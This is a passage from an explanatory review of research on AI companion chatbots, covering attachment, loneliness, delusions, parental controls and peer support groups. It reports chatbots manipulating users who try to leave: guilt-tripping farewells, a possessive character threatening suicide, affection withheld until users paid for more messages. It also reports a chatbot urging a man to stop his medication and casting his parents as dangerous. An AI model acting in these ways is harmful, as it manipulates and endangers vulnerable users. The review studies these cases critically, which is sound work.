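The warm versions lost most of their advantage because people gradually enjoyed them less and the cold ones more. A company that chose between the versions based on first-day ratings would overestimate how much users would enjoy the warm one a month later.

By contrast, sadness at the end of each week's conversations, the researchers' main measure of attachment, rose by about 1.9 points a week on average, and faster with the warm versions. Yet people felt less connected and less understood as the weeks passed, unlike in a deepening friendship, where the excitement may fade but people usually feel they know each other better.

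More warmth did not always produce more attachment. Of the five settings, λ = 0.5 had the strongest effects on engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship. The curves that Kirk and colleagues fitted to engagement and attachment have this general form, where *b*, *c* and *d* are positive:

rating = *a* + *b*λ − *c*λ² − *d*λ³

At λ = 0.5, λ² is 0.25 and λ³ is 0.125, so the last two terms subtract little. At λ = 1 they count in full and the rating drops, apparently because people found the warmest version excessive.

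The researchers scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model was about as warm as their chatbot at λ = 0.27. General-purpose chatbots were therefore already about halfway between the unmodified Llama and λ = 0.5, the setting at which people became most attached. The study tested only five settings, so the true peak could be some way above or below 0.5.

Giving the chatbot a memory made little difference, although most participants noticed it. People saw a chatbot with a memory as slightly more of a friend, but they liked it no better. A month of short conversations may not be enough for a shared history to matter much.

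#### Early signs, or dependence?

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23.4% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less over the month, which the researchers describe as a sign that dependence is forming.

That share is less alarming than it sounds, because about a quarter of people would have landed in each of the four possible groups if everyone's liking and wanting had drifted up or down at random. The differences between versions of the chatbot are more informative. For every 20 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern, which implies rates of roughly 26% and 21%. When the warm chatbot also discussed emotional topics and the cold one discussed politics, there was one extra case for every 12 people.

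The measure of wanting also has a weakness. Participants' sadness rose mainly in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot, so they may have been reacting to the ending rather than growing more attached week by week.

The researchers also used a measure that didn't rely on self-reports. They told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the chatbot, for no extra pay. After a month of use, 44% did so, compared with 28% of those who had used it once. But people weren't randomly assigned to the month-long or single-use trial, and the warm versions received no more goodbyes overall than the cold ones. Curiosity may explain some of the goodbyes to the coldest chatbot, and 16% of people felt worse about it after saying goodbye.

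The best evidence that people can come to want AI companionship is that a month with a warm chatbot made them more likely to say they would seek it in future. A single session had no such effect. Saying this doesn't mean they had formed a habit they couldn't break, and because sessions lasted no more than ten minutes, participants couldn't have used the study's chatbot heavily. The trials show how a desire for AI companionship can begin, but not how often it becomes dependence.

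#### A better mood, but no better health

People felt a little better right after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, though this advantage shrank over time. By the end of the month, the two groups had similar emotional health (depression, anxiety and general wellbeing) and similar social health (loneliness and contact with others).

The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed their feelings and personal lives for a month ended with worse emotional health than those who discussed politics. The difference was 0.09 standard deviations, roughly a drop from the 50th to the 46th percentile.

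This does not necessarily mean that the emotional conversations did harm. Compared with people who had used the chatbot only once, the emotional group was no worse off, and the politics group was better off by 0.16 standard deviations. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional group missed a benefit of talking about something else. That is plausible, but it relies on a non-randomised comparison between the two trials, and it is unclear why debating public policy with a chatbot would benefit emotional health.

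### Goodbyes that call for an answer

Users of companion apps have to decide when to end a conversation, a decision the researchers made in the trials, and some chatbots make stopping harder. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and they collected 200 replies to this goodbye from each app.

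On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user from leaving. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for wellness and produced no such replies, so companion chatbots can evidently work without this kind of manipulation.

The researchers then tried five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a manipulative reply or a friendly farewell. They could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes.

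| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time people stayed | Messages they sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Suggests that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
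| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested |
| Friendly farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

(The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics.)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the friendly farewell did. The most effective reply was "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which made people curious. Other replies made people answer out of annoyance. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued. In these, about three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving, and many were just being polite.

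De Freitas and colleagues report that manipulative replies increased engagement by up to 14 times, but the most effective tactic added only about 82 seconds to the conversation. The study may also exaggerate the role of manipulation, because it compared replies that all invite an answer with a friendly farewell that ends the conversation. A harmless question about the user's plans for the evening might have kept people talking too.

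Users can receive these replies only if they say goodbye, which they did in about 12% of conversations on Flourish and 23% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. If 37.4% of goodbyes received a manipulative reply, about 4 to 9% of conversations would include one. Someone who has one conversation a day would then receive one every two or three weeks. Heavy users would receive them more often, because people say goodbye more in long conversations.

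Companies that earn money from subscriptions and advertising have a reason to keep people talking, but they may not have tuned these replies to do so. The tactics that were most common on the apps were the least effective in the experiment, and a company trying to hold people as long as possible would presumably rely more on curiosity. Some of the replies could be a by-product of role-play, since many characters on these apps play friends or lovers and the clingy lover is a familiar figure in fiction. Manipulative farewells may also be bad for business. In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that they made people more inclined to leave the app for good and to criticise it to others.

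### Needs, quarrels and break-ups

When a relationship lasts for months, a chatbot has many more chances to keep the person from leaving. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot as young adults, mostly at ages 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories.

Some of the chatbots expressed needs. One woman said that hers kept asking whether she really loved it, however often she swore she did. When a student told ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. Someone who feels responsible for a chatbot has a reason to come back even when they would rather sleep, so expressions of need can increase the desire to talk without making the conversation more enjoyable.

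A chatbot's affection could also depend on the user's efforts. After arguments, one woman's chatbot would block her until she won back its affection. Making up used so many messages that she ran out of free ones and had to pay for more. While another woman was visiting her boyfriend, her chatbot sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else.

In the worst case, a woman tried to leave a Character.AI character that had become possessive and insulting, and it threatened suicide. She knew it wasn't a person, but the threat frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another relationship with a chatbot. Another woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed the support, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should.

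The study had 16 volunteers, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted about their relationships online, so it can't show how common any of this is. Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design these chatbots to hold on tightly to their users. That is clearly fair for the limit on free messages, but less clear for the rest. Six of the 16 had relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek, which companies don't sell as romantic partners. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book.

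A company is responsible for what its chatbot does to people who want to leave, even if no one intended it. The company can train the model not to threaten suicide.

The same interviews include people who value these relationships. An autistic man said that his companion understood his problems with his family and that this helped his mental health. He thought it was well worth the $40. The woman who later deleted Replika had a companion that encouraged her to go out and talk to people, though it added that she would always have it.

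### What the chatbot pushes aside

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines *emotional reliance* as turning to an AI for emotional support, which can be harmless. The paper calls it *overreliance* when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the person's autonomy. Strong feelings or long hours alone are not enough to identify dependence.

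To study the difference, they listed 14 behaviours that might indicate overreliance and searched for them in 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, leaving out purely fictional role-play. They found at least one of the behaviours in 63.2% of the conversations.

Most of these people may not have relied on their chatbot too much. The two most common behaviours, which made up 62% of all instances, were sharing details of one's private life and treating the chatbot as a genuine companion. One user's question about a chatbot's "life as a spy" counted as treating it as a companion. The signs closest to the definition were rare. In five conversations, users suggested that they had no need to talk to others, and one user returned compulsively. Five conversations contained 61% of all the messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours, so a few people accounted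 for most of them.

The researchers looked separately for harm linked to the chatbot and found it in 12 conversations (10.5%), mostly negative emotions and dependency. They recorded only one case of the chatbot displacing a human relationship, but transcripts are a poor way to detect displacement because people seldom tell a chatbot what they would otherwise have been doing.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), Namvarpour, Chang and Razi analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had judged likely to be by teenagers. In these posts, dependence showed less in how often people used a chatbot than in what they neglected for it. One user talked to a chatbot almost every day while giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. Another knew exams were close but kept choosing the chatbot over revision.

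The losses could be hard for others to see. One student did well in several difficult classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were still thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke. A parent who checked only grades would have missed this. Another user felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, which the user knew wasn't real. That guilt might not have shown up in the user's screen time either.

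Asking what a chatbot displaces also avoids assuming that every heavy user is harmed. A teenager who spends two hours a night with one may have lost very little if she used to spend that time watching television, but she has lost something she needs if she used to spend it asleep or with friends. A chatbot can even help people reconnect with others. One user in the Reddit posts practised romantic conversations with a chatbot and then felt confident enough to tell a crush how they felt.

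The test can still mislead, because the loss may have come first. If a boy turns to a chatbot after his friends drop him, it may look as if the chatbot replaced them. Reddit posts can't show which came first. They also can't show how common dependence is, because Namvarpour and colleagues searched specifically for posts about attachment, distress and overuse. Better evidence that chatbots can cause the loss comes from a 2026 randomised trial, cited by Chen and Hiniker, in which a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from human relationships for some groups.

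### Do companions make people less lonely?

The evidence is mixed on whether companions make users lonelier by displacing other people. Bengio and colleagues cite some studies that link heavy use to more loneliness, some in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and others that found no measurable effect on social health or emotional dependence.

Companion chatbots can also benefit their users. De Freitas and colleagues, who criticise how the apps respond when users say goodbye, cite their own earlier research showing that companions can relieve loneliness, largely because people feel heard. One participant in Nguyen and colleagues' study credited a chatbot with helping to keep her alive. It had also encouraged her to see a doctor if her health got worse. She later felt guilty for not giving it enough time and sad that it seemed less invested in their relationship, so it may have both helped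 her a great deal and left her dependent on it.

Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, 244 of whom donated their chat transcripts. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using the platform, but about half described a chatbot as a friend, companion or romantic partner. More than 80% of the donated sessions were about emotional or social support.

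More intense chatbot use initially seemed to go with higher wellbeing, but among people with few friends or relatives to confide in, it went with lower wellbeing, especially if they were seeking companionship. People who were more willing to share sensitive information with a chatbot also had lower wellbeing, whereas confiding in other people usually goes with feeling better.

Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, says that many people feel lonelier when they use chatbots for company. The study can't show that chatbots cause this, because isolated and unhappy people have more reason to seek a chatbot's company and more sensitive things to tell it.

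#### Three answers from the same people

Studies can disagree because they compare users with different people. Suppose that newcomers to a city score 8 out of 10 for loneliness when they arrive, and half of them start using an AI companion. Six months later, all the newcomers have made a few friends, and users and non-users among them both score 6. Lifelong residents, who rarely use companions, score 3.

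| Comparison | Loneliness scores | What a researcher might conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Companion users now and when they arrived | 6 and 8 | Companions reduce loneliness |
| Companion users and long-term residents | 6 and 3 | Companions increase loneliness |
| Companion users and other newcomers | 6 and 6 | Companions have no effect |

The last conclusion is correct here because the two groups of newcomers were equally lonely at the start. Researchers can make groups similar in this way by randomly assigning people to them.

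Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trials used a chatbot. Warm and cold versions had the same effect on loneliness over a month, but this doesn't show that having a chatbot makes no difference compared with having none. The closest thing to a comparison group without a chatbot was a group that used one for a single session, and people weren't randomly assigned between that group and the others.

#### How much, and for whom?

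The amount of use also differs. Participants in the main trial talked to their chatbot for only five to ten minutes a day, while one of the Reddit users was giving up sleep and schoolwork to talk to one. A lonely person can get ten minutes of comfort a day without giving anything up, but two hours a day would take time from other activities, so heavy use could increase loneliness even if short conversations relieve it.

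People also differ in how strongly they respond. In the trial, those who had already used AI heavily scored about 11 points higher on sadness after the week's conversations than those who had rarely or never used it, and about 20 points higher on inclination to seek AI companionship in future. Participants with poorer social health found the chatbot less engaging than others did, yet they were more interested in AI companionship afterwards. They may have been hoping for something these conversations hadn't given them.

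Kirk and colleagues ran 104 tests of whether any group was especially sensitive to a warm chatbot that discussed emotional topics, and found no reliable differences. The groups that became more attached did so with every version, including the cold ones. Making chatbots colder might therefore reduce attachment a little for everyone, but no more for the people most at risk.

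## What do partners, parents and friends see, and what can they do?

Partners, parents and friends see how chatbot use affects a person's sleep, work and relationships, but they rarely see the conversations. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) compares their accounts with those of users. The researchers, mostly at King's College London, analysed 185 reports sent to a support group, the Human Line Project, between August 2025 and February 2026.

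In 95 of the reports, users described harm to their own mental health. The other 90 came from people close to a user, including 40 first-degree relatives, 30 current or former partners and eight friends. Clinicians working in pairs read each report and recorded what it clearly described.

| What the report described | First-hand | Second-hand | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% | 56.8% |
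| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% | 40.5% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% | 33.0% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% | 21.1% |
| Job loss | 13.7% | 20.0% | 16.8% |
| Compulsive use of the chatbot | 21.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% | 11.4% |

(Insight here means recognising that one's beliefs may be mistaken or part of an illness.)

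Four second-hand reports described a death by suicide. The reports can't show whether a chatbot contributed to any of these deaths.

Relatives wrote mostly about what anyone in the house could see, such as a husband who no longer went out. Users wrote more about how drawn they felt to the chatbot and what it had told them. Twenty users said it had encouraged harm, but only one relative did, probably because few relatives had read the chats.

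### Why the two kinds of account differ

The largest gap, 53.9 percentage points, is for isolation. Morrin and colleagues suggest that people often can't recognise what is happening to them during a delusional episode, and that relatives may also be reporting more severe or more conspicuous cases.

Poor insight is a good explanation for part of the difference. People who report their own harm must already suspect that the chatbot caused it, so those who still trust it completely appear only in their relatives' reports. Relatives described ongoing symptoms in 26.7% of cases and users in 6.3%, and all eight reports of recovery came from users.

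The evidence on severity is mixed. Divorce and loss of child custody appear only in second-hand reports, but hospital admissions were almost equally common in first-hand and second-hand reports. Admission is a rough measure of severity because people who don't think they are ill may refuse to go to hospital.

The questions also differed. The relatives' form had a direct question about withdrawal from other people and listed isolation again among the harms to tick. It had no question about earlier diagnoses, which is partly why 54.7% of first-hand reports mentioned a psychiatric diagnosis and only 8.9% of second-hand ones did. If omitting a question can contribute to a 46-point gap, asking about isolation twice could account for much of the gap in isolation. The difference in questions is a weaker explanation for the gap in loss of insight, which clinicians had to infer mostly from relatives'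 own words.

The two sets of reports also describe different people, so the gaps don't measure how much a typical user fails to notice.

The 55.1% is the share of reports that described delusions. Because only people who wanted to report harm sent one, neither this figure nor the other percentages measure how common these problems are among chatbot users. Nobody knows how many users had similar experiences without reporting them, or how many used the same chatbots without trouble. The researchers couldn't verify diagnoses, and the clinicians agreed only moderately on whether a report described delusions (a kappa of 0.52). The head of the support group is one of the paper's authors, and two others have OpenAI funding for unrelated research. The reports are useful as an early warning of the kinds of harm that doctors and developers should look for.

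### A third party in the relationship

A chatbot can change a household even when nobody in it is deluded. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (Wang and Luppi, 2026) examines 131 posts, videos and articles about people who use chatbots to write to a partner or work out what a partner meant. Wang and Luppi call the result a "covert triad", in which two people seem to be talking alone but one is secretly getting help from a third party.

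Partners who find out that a chatbot wrote the messages they received often feel deceived. One woman learned that her husband had used ChatGPT to write every card he had given her and several months of apologies. People who use chatbots this way tend to say that the feelings are theirs and only the wording is the chatbot's. But someone receiving an apology may see the effort of finding the words as part of what makes it sincere.

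People also use chatbots to judge their disputes. A man whose girlfriend kept asking ChatGPT about their relationship said he felt "ambushed with the thoughts and opinions of a robot" when they argued. In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), a study of young adults in the United States, one participant described getting ChatGPT to agree with him before confronting someone, which made him more confident. He would then suggest that they ask the chatbot together, but it was hardly neutral because he had already told it his side and got it to agree.

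Chatbots asked to judge a relationship don't always side with the user. One writer uploaded her full chat history with her boyfriend, and the chatbot told her that he was the better communicator. Uploading chats also gives a company private messages that the other person may never have agreed to share.

Wang and Luppi searched for phrases such as "boyfriend using AI to text me", so they probably found more secrecy and conflict than is typical. They also found a couple who kept having the same argument about chores until they asked ChatGPT, in voice mode, to explain each of them to the other. The woman said it helped because neither of them "had to be the bad guy". Couples in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), who answered a chatbot's questions together, also described it as a neutral mediator. In both cases, each partner could correct what the other told the chatbot.

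#### When the chatbot is the partner

Some people have a romantic relationship with both a chatbot and a person. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyzed 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for people with AI partners. It found that 4.1% of posts came from people whose human partner knew about the chatbot and 0.7% from people who kept it secret. Secrecy may be more common than that, since people keeping a secret have a reason not to post about it.

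Being open about an AI companion lets couples negotiate, though it doesn't remove the conflict. A man interviewed for *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) had spent Valentine's Day with his AI partner, which made his girlfriend uncomfortable. They talked about it and agreed on new boundaries. Other couples may find this harder. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) describes users who, after getting used to constant validation from a chatbot, had less patience for ordinary disagreements with people.

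In the worst cases, the chatbot turns the user against their family. Aquilina and colleagues list a press report in which a mother described her son's delusional breakdown. She said a chatbot advised him to stop taking prescribed medication and portrayed his parents as dangerous. If he believed his parents were dangerous, he could have seen anything they did to help as a threat.

### What parents see and miss

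Parents also worry that their children will stop bringing problems to them and confide in a chatbot instead. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared 1,489 posts from Reddit communities for teenagers with 139 from communities for parents, all mentioning young people's use of AI companions. Several parents feared this because a chatbot is always available and never refuses anything. Some teenagers confirmed that it happens, including one who said they now told ChatGPT everything and their parents and friends nothing.

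| What the posts discussed | Teenagers' posts | Parents' posts |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |
| Using AI for romance or sex | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment or dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |

Berkane and colleagues attribute the pattern to what parents can notice from outside. Hours of late-night use are easy to spot, and sexual messages stand out when a parent scrolls through a chat. A conversation about a fight with a friend looks like any other, so parents tend to miss that their child is using the chatbot for emotional support. Parents' responses also depended on what they could see. In their posts, 39% described restricting access and 37% monitoring, but only 3% described using the chatbot with their child.

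The posts could look like this even if parents knew about the emotional support, because parents usually post on these forums after a nasty discovery. Few would write in to say that their daughter had talked to a chatbot about a friend and felt better. However, most young people in the survey covered by HealthDay had told nobody about seeking mental health advice from a chatbot, so parents probably do miss a lot of it.

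If a father finds sexual role-play on his son's phone and deletes the app, he may also be removing the only place where the boy talks about being lonely. He can't take that into account unless his son tells him.

### Talking to someone who holds a false belief

Mental health services usually advise relatives not to argue with a delusion or pretend to share it. They suggest asking calmly about the belief, responding to the fear or excitement behind it, and staying in touch. The 185 reports can't show whether this works when a chatbot is involved, because the relatives' form included no question about what they had tried or what had helped.

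The example of the man who suspects his neighbours shows why staying in touch could matter. The chatbot's twenty facts left him 97% sure, but if his sister gives him an equally strong fact in the neighbours' favour on ten of those nights, he ends up 37% sure. If he decides that she is working with the neighbours, he disregards her facts and is 97% sure again. She would therefore do better to lose an argument if that keeps him listening to her.

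She could also question how the chatbot selects its facts without disputing any of them. She might suggest that they start a new conversation together, with the chatbot's memory off, and ask for the best innocent explanation. A chatbot's earlier replies influence its later ones, so it should be less likely to support the theory in a new conversation. This is a reasonable inference from how chatbots work, but it isn't a tested treatment, and the new conversation could go wrong too. If he is frightened or hasn't slept for days, getting him medical help matters more than addressing the theory.

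#### Exploring a chatbot together

For teenagers who haven't become attached to a chatbot, a small study looked at an approach that parents rarely try. In *Exploring AI Companions Together*, Gupta, Kiyohara and colleagues (2026) asked families with children aged 13 to 15 to use Character.AI for four weeks. Parent and child first talked to characters together and listed which behaviour they considered fine, doubtful or unacceptable. The teenagers then used the app alone, with short daily check-ins in which they shared as much as they wanted.

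Parents learned things they might not have learned from a chat log. One mother watched her daughter invent a fake Instagram name when a character asked for hers. Another realised that her son was slow to notice sexual undertones. A girl took a character's encouragement to drink heavily as a joke until her mother pointed it out. When the teenagers created their own characters, some were surprised by how little text it took to produce a personality, and this made the other characters seem less real.

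Sixteen families started the study and 11 finished, all with the mother as the participating parent. Only one teenager had used an AI companion before. The study had no comparison group, and it didn't measure whether the teenagers became less dependent on chatbots or more likely to ask for help later. One boy admitted that he insulted the characters when his mother wasn't there, so parents who join in don't see exactly how their children behave alone. Exploring chatbots together looks like a sensible introduction for a curious 13-year-old, but it is unlikely to work as well for a 16-year-old who already confides in one every night and doesn't want a parent there.

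### Parental controls and distress alerts

OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes what parents can do in ChatGPT. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts if both agree. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off its memory or voice mode, and receive an alert if the teenager seems to be in acute distress. The parent also gets a notification if the teenager unlinks the accounts, but can't read the teenager's conversations.

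In August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which turns on stricter settings for accounts the company believes belong to people under 18. OpenAI also added alerts about eating disorders. According to Fortune (2026), the company wants the teen version to be safe even without parental controls, which matters because many parents will never link an account.

Google's Gemini offers parents less choice. According to Nield's *I Analyzed the Seven Biggest AI Chatbots*, parents who manage a child's Google account can switch Gemini on or off but can't adjust how it behaves. Google automatically applies extra protections to users it identifies as under 18, including some against emotional dependence. But parents in *Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (2026) wanted a chatbot adapted to their own wishes and their child's needs.

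Teenagers can get around many of these controls. Nield points out that anyone can use ChatGPT in a browser without an account, although OpenAI says its default limits for under-18s then apply. In tests for Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after the tester claimed to be 13. Teenagers could also leave the study mode a parent had scheduled by deleting one word from their message.

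#### Do the alerts arrive?

Common Sense Media also tested the alerts, and none arrived. Its testers created more than a dozen accounts for invented teenagers, linked each to a parent's account, and disclosed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating in conversations that lasted from under five minutes to an hour.

Two other accounts, which the testers used for weeks, produced two alerts each. Before the launch of the teen version, one account received 541 messages that psychiatrists had judged serious enough to call for crisis resources. Its alerts came three hours and three days after the first such message. After the launch, the other account received 251 such messages, and both of its alerts came within an hour.

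OpenAI told the L.A. Times (*ChatGPT's teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026) that most of the testing might have finished before the parental controls were fully active. Accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, a requirement OpenAI added to its help pages after seeing a draft of the findings. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

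It doesn't report how many accounts had been linked for long enough, so the strength of this evidence is uncertain. But if there were only six, and alerts worked 40% of the time, the chance that all six would fail is 0.6^6, or about 5%. So even a few fair tests, if the alerts failed all of them, would make it unlikely that alerts reliably catch a first disclosure.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how alarming a message is. This is uncertain, because the older accounts had sent hundreds of serious messages and so had many more chances to trigger an alert. Either way, parents can't take the absence of an alert as a sign that their child is fine.

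More sensitive alerts would produce more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 teenagers with linked accounts are in acute danger in a given week. If an automated system detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it will produce about 500 false alarms, and only about one alert in seven will be correct. OpenAI has people review flagged conversations before it alerts parents, which should remove many of the false alarms but takes time.

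These tests measured whether alerts arrive, but an alert helps only if the parent responds well. One of the invented teenagers lived with an abusive father, and Common Sense Media counted the missing alert in her case as a failure. For a real girl in that position, an alert to her father could have been dangerous.

The evidence for milder controls is also thin. OpenAI reports that in nearly half of cases, teenagers paused or ended the chat within five minutes of a reminder to take a break, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*. Many of those chats might have ended by then without a reminder. OpenAI could test this by showing the reminders to only a random half of users.

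#### Alerts for adults

Adults who use ChatGPT can nominate another adult to be alerted if they may be at serious risk of self-harm, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The nominee has to accept. If an automated system detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and encourages the user to reach out to them first. Trained staff then review the case. Any alert gives only the general reason for concern and includes none of the conversation.

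This respects the user's choice, but it would miss much of what relatives described in the 185 reports. The alerts cover self-harm but not delusions, and only 11 of the reports mentioned suicidal thoughts. Someone who believes his wife is part of a plot won't nominate her, and can remove her if he did so earlier. Couples would have to set up the alerts while both are well. Psychologists supported the feature in OpenAI's announcement, citing social connection as a protection against suicide, but OpenAI gave no results showing that the alerts prevent harm.

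### Clinical help

Fewer than a third of the 185 reports mentioned that the person had seen a health professional. The real share may be higher, because some reports may have left this out. The reports also don't show whether treatment helped.

The evidence on how families can help is better for psychosis in general. Programmes that teach relatives about the illness and help the family communicate and solve problems have reduced relapses in randomised trials. Most of those trials predate chatbots like these, so it is uncertain how well the programmes work when the patient is using one that supports the delusion. There is no obvious reason to withhold the programmes in the meantime.

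Doctors need to know about the chatbot too. A woman in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* used a chatbot to research her medication and later stopped taking the medication, and her doctor didn't know how she had made that decision. She and several other participants liked the idea of sharing conversations with a therapist if they could control what was shared. A relative can suggest this, or offer to go along to an appointment. A worried wife can also tell her husband's doctor what she has seen at home, even if confidentiality prevents the doctor from telling her anything about him.

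### Protecting someone without taking over

#### Adults

An adult has the right to hold strange beliefs, to love a chatbot and to keep both private. A husband who dislikes his wife's AI companion can tell her so, ask her to limit the time it takes from their marriage, or leave. His dislike doesn't entitle him to read her chats, and it isn't evidence that she is ill.

Secret monitoring is also likely to backfire when someone really is deluded. If a man who thinks people are spying on him discovers that his wife has been reading his messages, she has confirmed part of his fear and given him good reason to stop trusting her. Asking him to show her the conversation takes longer but leaves his trust intact.

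If he is in immediate danger, threatens someone else or can no longer look after himself, relatives should call emergency services or a crisis line even if he objects. Sixteen of the 185 reports described an involuntary admission to hospital. Laws on such admissions vary, but they generally require a serious risk or a need for treatment, not just an odd theory of physics.

#### Teenagers

Parents have a duty to protect their children, so they can set limits that a spouse can't. They can keep phones out of the bedroom at night or refuse to allow a companion app. A 13-year-old needs more limits than a 17-year-old, who will soon make these decisions alone.

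But teenagers also need somewhere to talk in private. Gupta and colleagues cite earlier research in which children who found monitoring invasive became more secretive and trusted their parents less. Berkane and colleagues argue for more conversation, and warn that parents could take their findings as a reason for closer surveillance. Parents who read every chat would also find a lot of harmless venting, and a teenager who knows her parents read her messages can switch to a chatbot they haven't heard of.

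Alerting parents to a serious risk without showing them the conversation is a reasonable compromise, as long as the teenager knows about the alerts in advance. It would be better to let teenagers who aren't safe at home name another trusted adult to receive them, as adult users of ChatGPT already can. Parents who decide to take a chatbot away should first ask what their child uses it for, and make sure someone is available at the times the child usually turns to it.

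## What do peer support groups offer, and do they help?

People who come out of a delusional spiral, or watch a relative go into one, often know nobody else who has been through it. Etienne Brisson, then a 25-year-old business coach in Quebec, was in that position in March 2025. He had a relative who believed he had built a sentient AI with ChatGPT and who had spent three weeks in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson wrote a questionnaire and sent it to people who had posted about similar experiences, mostly on Reddit. According to *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (Patriquin, 2025), ten people replied in the first week, and six of them described a death or a hospital stay.

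By the end of that month Brisson had founded the Human Line Project, which collects such reports through an online form and runs a support group on the chat platform Discord. Futurism counted over two dozen active members in July 2025, when the form had drawn more than 50 reports. By November there were nearly 200 members and nearly 250 reports of harm, according to Dupré's *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026) also gives about 200 members, while The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*, from around mid-2026, gives about 400. Members include relatives and a few researchers and mental health professionals, so not all of them have had delusions. About 20 people a week attend the video meetings.

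### How the group works

The group was easy to join at first, and several people who were still deep in a delusion got in. They posted long messages about it, often written by a chatbot, and argued with anyone who doubted them. Moderators now meet applicants on a video call before letting them in. New members then write an introduction and can read everyone else's, and many are startled by how similar the stories are.

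Vetting makes the group safer for members, but it probably keeps out some of the people in the worst trouble. Brisson and the moderators say they have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt.

Former users and relatives need different things. Someone who has just come out of a spiral often wants to talk through the whole delusion, including how good it felt, which can be very hard for relatives to hear. A moderator who goes by Dex is getting divorced from a woman who believes she communicates with spirits through ChatGPT. He told Michigan Public that the hardest members to deal with are those who still speak of their chatbot with reverence. The group therefore gives relatives their own channels and calls. Gambling support groups made a similar choice. According to EBSCO, Gamblers Anonymous dates to 1957 and Gam-Anon, its counterpart for families, to 1958.

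Former users and relatives still meet in a general weekly call, where former users hear how a spiral affects a family and relatives hear what the person they lost got from the chatbot. Dex learned that people in a spiral feel important and heard, and he wondered whether he had failed to make his wife feel that way.

Relatives can benefit even if the user never recovers. A woman called Marie, whose mother has a close relationship with a chatbot, said she no longer worries about wearing out her husband and friends by talking about it. Another woman exchanged texts with Dex from the top of the stairs while her son screamed and threw things in the basement. But Dex joined hoping to find a way to reach his wife, and he has given up on that.

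At first, members spent much of their time reading transcripts, learning how language models work and comparing words that kept turning up in their chats, such as "recursion" and "spiral". Now they mostly keep each other company. They share photos of their pets, make art together and remind each other to go outside. Some members are online at any hour, so a person who feels alone at night can write to a human instead of a chatbot. If someone relapses, the moderators get in touch to tell them they can come back.

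The Hustle reports that supporters use LEAP, a method used with other forms of psychosis, in which they empathise and look for common ground before trying to change anyone's mind. The moderators insist that the group is no substitute for professional therapy, and the project refers people to counselling. Volunteers can't diagnose an illness, adjust medication or keep someone physically safe.

### How James got out

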